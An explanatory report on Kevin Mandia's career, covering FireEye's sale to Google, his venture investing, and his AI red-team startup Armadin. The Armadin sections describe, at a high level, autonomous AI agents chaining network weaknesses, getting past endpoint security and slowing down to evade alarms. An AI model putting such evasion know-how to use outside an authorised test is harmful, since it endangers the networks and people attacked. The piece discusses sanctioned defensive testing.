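Mandia mainly asked for a confidential way to report break-ins. He wanted victims to send technical evidence quickly to one central agency, as Cheddar reported, and to tell the people affected later, once they knew the facts. A victim may have useful technical evidence on the first day but need three months to work out what it has lost. If the law requires only a public disclosure at the end, other companies get the warning months too late.

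Senators were considering whether to make such reports compulsory and to protect companies from lawsuits in return. Smith was in favour, and Mandia agreed provided that the reports stayed confidential. In his written statement to the House three days later, Mandia put more weight on incentives. He suggested copying the Federal Aviation Administration's system, which lets pilots and controllers report safety problems without punishment, and he wanted a legal guarantee that nobody could use a company's report against it in a civil case. He also asked the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to draw more on private firms.

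FireEye could have gained from both ideas, as a breach victim and as a firm that sold expertise. The argument about speed is still good, and FireEye's own behaviour supports it, since the company was sharing evidence before it knew what the intruders had taken. The legal protection is harder to judge, because customers harmed by a careless company might need those same reports to prove their case.

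### Selling the FireEye name

On 2 June 2021, FireEye agreed to sell its network, email and endpoint security products and the FireEye name to Symphony Technology Group, a private equity firm, for $1.2 billion. The company kept its consulting and threat intelligence businesses and the newer software built on them.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised FireEye, the split would let each business invest faster and concentrate on its own products. Another reason was that Mandiant had lost many sales because customers did not want FireEye products, as CRN's *Mandiant Leaders Eligible For $196.9M In Payouts In Google Deal* reported. A company that used a rival's security software might have hired Mandiant's investigators, but it had less reason to buy from a firm that was also trying to replace that software.

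The company renamed itself Mandiant, Inc. on 4 October 2021. Symphony combined the FireEye products with a business it had bought from McAfee and, as Converge Digest reported, relaunched them as Trellix in January 2022. Mandiant's revenue from the business it kept rose by 21% in 2021, to $483.5 million. Its reported profit of $918.6 million came from the sale of the products, so it is a poor measure of how the remaining business performed.

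### How Google came to buy Mandiant

In June and July 2021, after announcing the split but before the company took the name Mandiant, Inc., Mandia spoke to directors one by one about a possible sale of the whole company, according to Mandiant's *Amendment to the Proxy Statement* (2022), a document for shareholders voting on the Google deal. The directors supported some introductory conversations with buyers.

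Mandiant began a formal search for a buyer after a board meeting on 7 December. Goldman Sachs contacted seven companies in the industry and five investment firms. By 22 February 2022 only Google and one other company remained. Mandiant identified the other bidder only as "Strategic A". Microsoft is an obvious candidate, because the press had reported its interest that month. Strategic A had missed the deadline for a written offer and had examined Mandiant's business less thoroughly than Google had. The board worried that Google would withdraw if it had to wait.

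Mandiant's directors asked Google for $24.00 a share and a conversation with its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about how committed Google was, but settled for $23.00 a share. Google Cloud's *Google Announces Intent to Acquire Mandiant* (2022) announced the deal on 8 March and valued it at about $5.4 billion, including Mandiant's net cash.

Google wanted to sell more cloud computing and depend less on advertising, and Fortune (2022) explained that Mandiant would help it offer cloud customers a fuller set of security services. In an email to staff, which Mandiant filed with regulators, Mandia said Google would help spread the firm's expertise to more organisations. He had made a similar argument for FireEye eight years earlier. The company's forecasts suggest another motive. Its managers expected revenue to double from $575 million in 2022 to about $1.18 billion in 2025, but they also expected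 the business to consume cash until 2025 if employees' stock awards were counted as a cash cost.

Shareholders filed twelve lawsuits claiming that Mandiant had told them too little about the deal. Mandiant denied this but published more detail, including on a possible conflict of interest, because Mandia was negotiating with a company that might become his employer. Google asked on 2 March for permission to make him an offer. The board made him wait until the two sides had agreed on the price in principle, and general talks about his pay began on 7 March, the day before the announcement. He is therefore unlikely to have accepted a lower price for the company in return for a better job, although he could easily have guessed that Google would want to keep him.

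Google Cloud's *Google Completes Acquisition of Mandiant* (2022) announced the completion on 12 September. Mandiant had been independent again for just over eleven months when it joined Google Cloud, and it kept its name.

### Did shareholders do well?

The answer depends heavily on when they bought.

| Starting point | FireEye or Mandiant share price | Change to Google's $23.00 |
|---|---|---|
| FireEye's stock market listing, September 2013 | $20.00 | up 15% |
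| Merger closes, 30 December 2013 | $43.69 | down 47% |
| Merger announced, 2 January 2014 | $41.13 | down 44% |
| Early 2017, several months after Mandia became chief executive | just over $10 | roughly doubled |
| Before reports of a takeover, 7 February 2022 | $15.06 | up 53% |

Mandiant's original owners did badly if they kept their FireEye shares until the sale to Google. The 21.5 million shares and options they received in the merger would have been worth at most about $495 million at Google's price. Including the cash they received in 2013, the total would be roughly $600 million, compared with the $1.05 billion the deal was apparently worth at the merger. Much of the loss was due to FireEye's high share price at the time of the merger, which had more than doubled within four months of listing.

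Mandia's own record as chief executive looks better, but the table overstates it by starting from the early 2017 price, after the shares had tumbled on the results of his first months in charge. Someone who bought when he took over in June 2016 would have gained less. Most of the later rise came at the end. Before the takeover reports of February 2022, the shares were still a quarter below their 2013 listing price, after more than five years under Mandia and the sale of the FireEye products.

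Google's price of $23.00 a share was good by the standards of the time. Goldman Sachs valued Mandiant by several methods. The amendment describes four of them, and $23.00 was above the range for three; the fourth range went up to $26.25. Goldman's opinion deserves some caution, because over two years it had earned about $514 million from Google's parent company and its affiliates, against $20 million from Mandiant. But the search had reached twelve possible buyers, and none of the others made a better offer in writing by the deadline.

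*Chronicles Of Mandiant*, from the analyst firm Forrester, called the FireEye years a "long and unproductive marriage". The sale prices support that description for FireEye's products more than for Mandiant's business. Symphony paid $1.2 billion for the products, which had been FireEye's main business when it bought Mandiant. Google paid $5.4 billion for the rest, including roughly $700 million in net cash. FireEye had added other acquisitions to Mandiant's business, so not all of its increase in value since 2013 came from Mandiant's own growth.

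Mandia held shares and stock awards worth $85.1 million at Google's price, according to the merger proxy Mandiant (2022) sent to shareholders. CRN put his possible payout at $98.6 million, but it seems to have counted some stock awards twice, once among his holdings and again in the compensation he would receive if he lost his job.

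## What has Mandia done since stepping back from running Mandiant?

Mandia ran Mandiant inside Google Cloud for about twenty months and stepped down as chief executive on 31 May 2024. In a letter to staff quoted in CRN's *Kevin Mandia Stepping Down As CEO At Google-Owned Mandiant*, he said that the integration with Google had made good progress and that he was leaving the firm to strong leaders.

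Sandra Joyce and Jurgen Kutscher took over Mandia's work. Joyce kept threat intelligence, the knowledge about attackers that Mandiant gathers from its cases, and Kutscher kept consulting. Cybersecurity Dive reported that both would answer directly to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, so Mandiant no longer had its own chief. A spokesperson said Google had no plans to drop the Mandiant name from the consulting business, but added that the company could "never guarantee the future".

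Mandia's work after stepping back doesn't suggest a quarrel with Google. He stayed on the board of Google Public Sector, which sells to government, and advised Kurian's team on security projects. He remained a strategic advisor until July 2025, according to GeekWire, which cited his LinkedIn profile.

Mandiant had about 500 employees when Mandia sold it to FireEye, and it was much larger when he left. Venables and Mandia (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, counted about 900 consultants and more than 400 intelligence analysts, who had worked on over 1,170 intrusions in the previous year. Mandia also noted that the median time intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's cases fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023. Ransomware probably explains some of this fall, because a criminal who wants a ransom has to announce the break-in. But victims had also become better at finding intruders. In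 Mandiant's early years nearly all of them learned of a breach from an outsider, and by 2023 only 54% did.

### Ballistic Ventures

Leaving Mandiant gave Mandia more time for Ballistic Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests only in cybersecurity. He had co-founded it in 2021, while still running FireEye and before Google offered to buy Mandiant. Opalesque's *Mandia named general partner of Ballistic Ventures* (2024) lists the other founders as Barmak Meftah, Ted Schlein, Jake Seid and Roger Thornton. Schlein came from the venture firm Kleiner Perkins.

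Ballistic Ventures announced its first fund, of $300 million, in May 2022. It had raised another $360 million by June 2024, and SecurityWeek's *Ballistic Ventures Closes $360 Million Cybersecurity-Focused Fund* reported that it had invested in 18 companies by then. One of them, Veza, sells software that controls who may use which data, and another, Alethea, detects disinformation campaigns. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security firm, had already bought a third, Talon.

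Mandia was at first a "strategic partner" at Ballistic, a title that let him keep his main job running Mandiant. During that time, he led Ballistic's investment in SpecterOps and was the second partner on five others, which together made up a third of the portfolio. In June 2024 he became a general partner, one of the people who choose a fund's investments and manage its money. He also advises the founders of companies Ballistic backs.

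He told Bloomberg that month that online crime had reached an "almost intolerable level". "If we just play defense, we're just playing goalie", he said. He wanted to impose "risk" and "pain" on criminals, partly by naming them in public, as Mandiant had done with Chinese military hackers in 2013. A venture fund is a less obvious way to do this, since most of what Ballistic's companies sell is protection, such as stronger login checks, which makes a criminal's work harder but doesn't punish anyone. Alethea comes closer, because its customers can expose the campaigns it finds.

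### SpecterOps and the federal committees

SpecterOps tests clients' defences and makes BloodHound, a program that maps how an intruder could move through a company's accounts. For example, a trainee's account might be able to reset the password of a help-desk account, which in turn controls a server that an administrator uses. Each permission may look harmless, but someone who steals the trainee's password can follow the chain to the administrator. BloodHound finds such chains so that the company can break them.

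Ballistic invested $8.5 million in SpecterOps in July 2023, and SpecterOps (2023) announced that Mandia would be an observer on its board, which normally means attending meetings without a vote. He became chair in October 2024. In the company's announcement (SpecterOps, 2024), he said it reminded him of "Mandiant in its early days". Like Mandiant, SpecterOps began with consultants' knowledge of attackers and turned it into software.

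In 2023, President Biden appointed Mandia to the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president on the security of communications networks. By June 2024 he was also on the advisory committee of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. He had left both committees by September 2026.

### What Armadin does

Mandia now runs Armadin, which launched publicly on 10 March 2026 with $189.9 million in funding. It sells AI agents (programs that choose their own next steps) that do the work of a red team.

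A human red team attacks a client for a limited time and then writes a report. The client's network keeps changing afterwards, and the next test may be a year away. Software that scans for known flaws can run far more often, but it tends to produce long lists of problems without showing which ones an intruder could use.

SiliconANGLE's *Kevin Mandia's Armadin raises record $189.9M to develop AI-driven cyberattack simulation software* (2026) describes how Armadin tries to fill this gap. Different agents handle different stages of an attack. One may look for exposed machines while another tries to gain wider permissions or move to the next computer, and they then combine what they find. At an aircraft maker, for example, an agent might find an old password in a shared document and try it on a forgotten test server. If that server can open the folder of wing designs, the three small oversights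 together allow a serious breach.

The client receives the full sequence, evidence that it worked, and advice on what to fix. The agents can then attack again to test the fix. Kleiner Perkins, an investor in the company, says in *Armadin* (2026) that an experienced human red team oversees the agents. Some oversight is necessary because a careless attack on a live network could do real damage.

Mandia had wanted to automate experts' work since his time at Foundstone. Evan Peña, one of Armadin's founders, said in Help Net Security's *Armadin secures $189.9 million to counter AI-driven cyber threats* that the company was putting decades of red-team experience into its AI models, and that the models were "outpacing our human operators at every turn". He was describing his own product on the day of its launch, so his claim is weak evidence of how well the agents perform.

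### Who founded Armadin, and when?

SiliconANGLE says Armadin was founded in 2024, while GeekWire gives September 2025. The later date is much more likely. It falls two months after Mandia finished advising Google, and *Armadin, Inc*, an entry in Preqin's database of private companies, also gives 2025. The company first announced itself, quietly, in late 2025, with $24 million in seed funding. The founders may have discussed the idea in 2024, but SiliconANGLE's date is probably a mistake.

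SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia's Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding* and Preqin both name four founders of Armadin: Mandia as chief executive, Travis Lanham as chief technology officer, Peña as chief offensive security officer and David Slater as chief architect. Shorter accounts leave some of them out. A Reuters report in Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026) mentions only Mandia, and Kleiner Perkins omits Slater.

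### The money behind it

The venture firm Accel led the funding that Armadin announced in March. The other investors were Google Ventures, Kleiner Perkins, Menlo Ventures, 8VC, Ballistic and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US national security. Armadin called the funding the largest combined seed and Series A (the round after seed) in cybersecurity history.

On 1 October 2026 Armadin announced another $255.5 million. Accel and Andreessen Horowitz led the round together, and Bain Capital Ventures and Redpoint joined. The round valued the company at more than $2.5 billion and brought its total funding to $445 million. The $189.9 million announced in March must include the $24 million of seed money, because the March and October figures alone add up to that total.

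About a year after it was founded, Armadin was valued at two and a half times the roughly $1 billion FireEye paid for Mandiant, which was nearly ten years old at the time.

Several of the early investors already had ties to Mandia. Ballistic is his own firm, Kleiner Perkins had backed Mandiant, and Google Ventures belongs to the parent company of his former employer. These investors know his work well, so their confidence is some evidence in the company's favor, but they may have been betting on Mandia more than on the product. Andreessen Horowitz's decision to co-lead the October round is a somewhat better sign, though venture firms have paid high prices for stakes in many AI companies that later disappointed them.

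Armadin sells to large companies and government bodies. HedgeCo.Net's *Armadin Raised $255.5 Million Series B at a Valuation Above $2.5 Billion* (2026) called the jump in value aggressive even for a security company, and questioned whether constant testing would bring in enough lasting revenue to justify it. It also suggested that investors check whether clients fix what the agents find. This is a sensible test, because finding weaknesses makes a client safer only if the client fixes them.

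### Will AI run most attacks?

Mandia predicted in a blog post for Armadin's launch that within a few years "virtually all cyberattacks will be AI-based". *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports the fuller argument he gave to the news site CyberScoop later that month.

One attacker can already create work for millions of defenders, who all have to repair the same flaw. Mandia thinks the speed of agents will make this imbalance worse. A human intruder has to read the result of each command before choosing the next, whereas an agent can follow hundreds of lines of attack at once and respond almost instantly. He said Armadin's own agents could get past the security software on a laptop or server in under an hour. They could also slow down to a human pace to avoid alarms triggered by unusually fast activity. He expected "a perfect storm for offense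 over the next year or two".

He concludes that defence has to become automatic too: "You cannot have a human in the loop for every defense decision". If an agent can log in at 02:13 and copy the wing designs a few seconds later, waking an analyst to approve blocking the account would take too long.

But automatic blocking can also do harm. The 02:13 login might belong to an engineer working from a hotel abroad, and a system that shut out everyone who behaved unusually could bring a company to a halt. An attacker might also trigger the blocks on purpose. Mandia objects to human approval of every decision, which leaves room for human approval of some. A company could let software lock a single laptop but have a person decide whether to disconnect a factory.

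Mandiant's own figures also suggest that approval was not the main source of delay in 2023, since half of the intruders in its cases had been inside for ten days or more before anyone detected them. An automatic defence would have helped those victims only if it had also noticed the intruders sooner.

Mandia sounded more hopeful in May 2024, when he wrote that AI's effect was the "big unknown" and that, although attackers would benefit, it could "tip the scales in favor of defenders". The two views are compatible, because in 2026 he was talking about the next year or two, and AI models had become far more capable by then. Each view also suited his employer. Google was selling security tools to defenders in 2024, and Armadin now sells simulated AI attacks, which companies will want more if they fear real ones. His commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make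 him wrong. He had a similar interest in warning companies about Chinese hackers in 2013, and that warning was well founded.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, took part in the same discussion and agreed with most of what Mandia said. He said AI was already discovering flaws at an exponential rate, but he had not seen the same growth in working attack code that could defeat the protections on modern processors. He thought that might take another six months to a year, or until some time between September 2026 and March 2027. That growth may already have started.

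Reports from late 2026 show how much intruders can still do with stolen logins. *FBI warns that FortiBleed credential-harvesting attacks are locking out firewall users* (Jones, October 2026) describes a worldwide campaign to steal passwords. It was run by an access broker, a criminal or group that breaks into networks and passes the access on, in this case to ransomware gangs. *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (Markovic, November 2026) reports that Russian spies were taking staff directories and identities from one breach and using them to pose as employees in the next.

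Criminals and spies were stealing passwords and impersonating staff long before they had AI. AI could make both easier, for instance by writing convincing messages in a colleague's style, so these cases are weak evidence against a forecast that still has years to run. They do suggest that a company worried about swarms of AI agents should first make sure that a stolen password isn't enough to get in.

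### Amazon's board

Amazon elected Mandia to its board on 8 September 2026. The company called cybersecurity "one of the most consequential risks and responsibilities" that organisations face, and said threats were changing quickly alongside AI. It expected his experience building and investing in security companies to help the board understand those changes.

The board had also lost its main security specialist a few months earlier, when Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency who had joined in 2020, stepped down. GeekWire pointed out that Alexander's experience was in government, while Mandia had spent two decades investigating breaches at companies.

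Mandia joined the Audit Committee of Amazon's board and its Security Committee, which oversees the company's cybersecurity policies and its response to serious incidents. Amazon awarded him stock then worth about $1.03 million, which vests in three annual installments starting in November 2027.

In *Kevin Mandia joins the Amazon board with 30-plus years in cybersecurity*, Zorz (2026) saw an advantage in having a director who still does security work. Mandia's work also creates possible conflicts of interest. Armadin and several of Ballistic's companies sell products that Amazon might want to buy, and Mandia would normally have to stay out of any decision to buy them. Google Ventures has also invested in Armadin, and Google is one of Amazon's main rivals in cloud computing.
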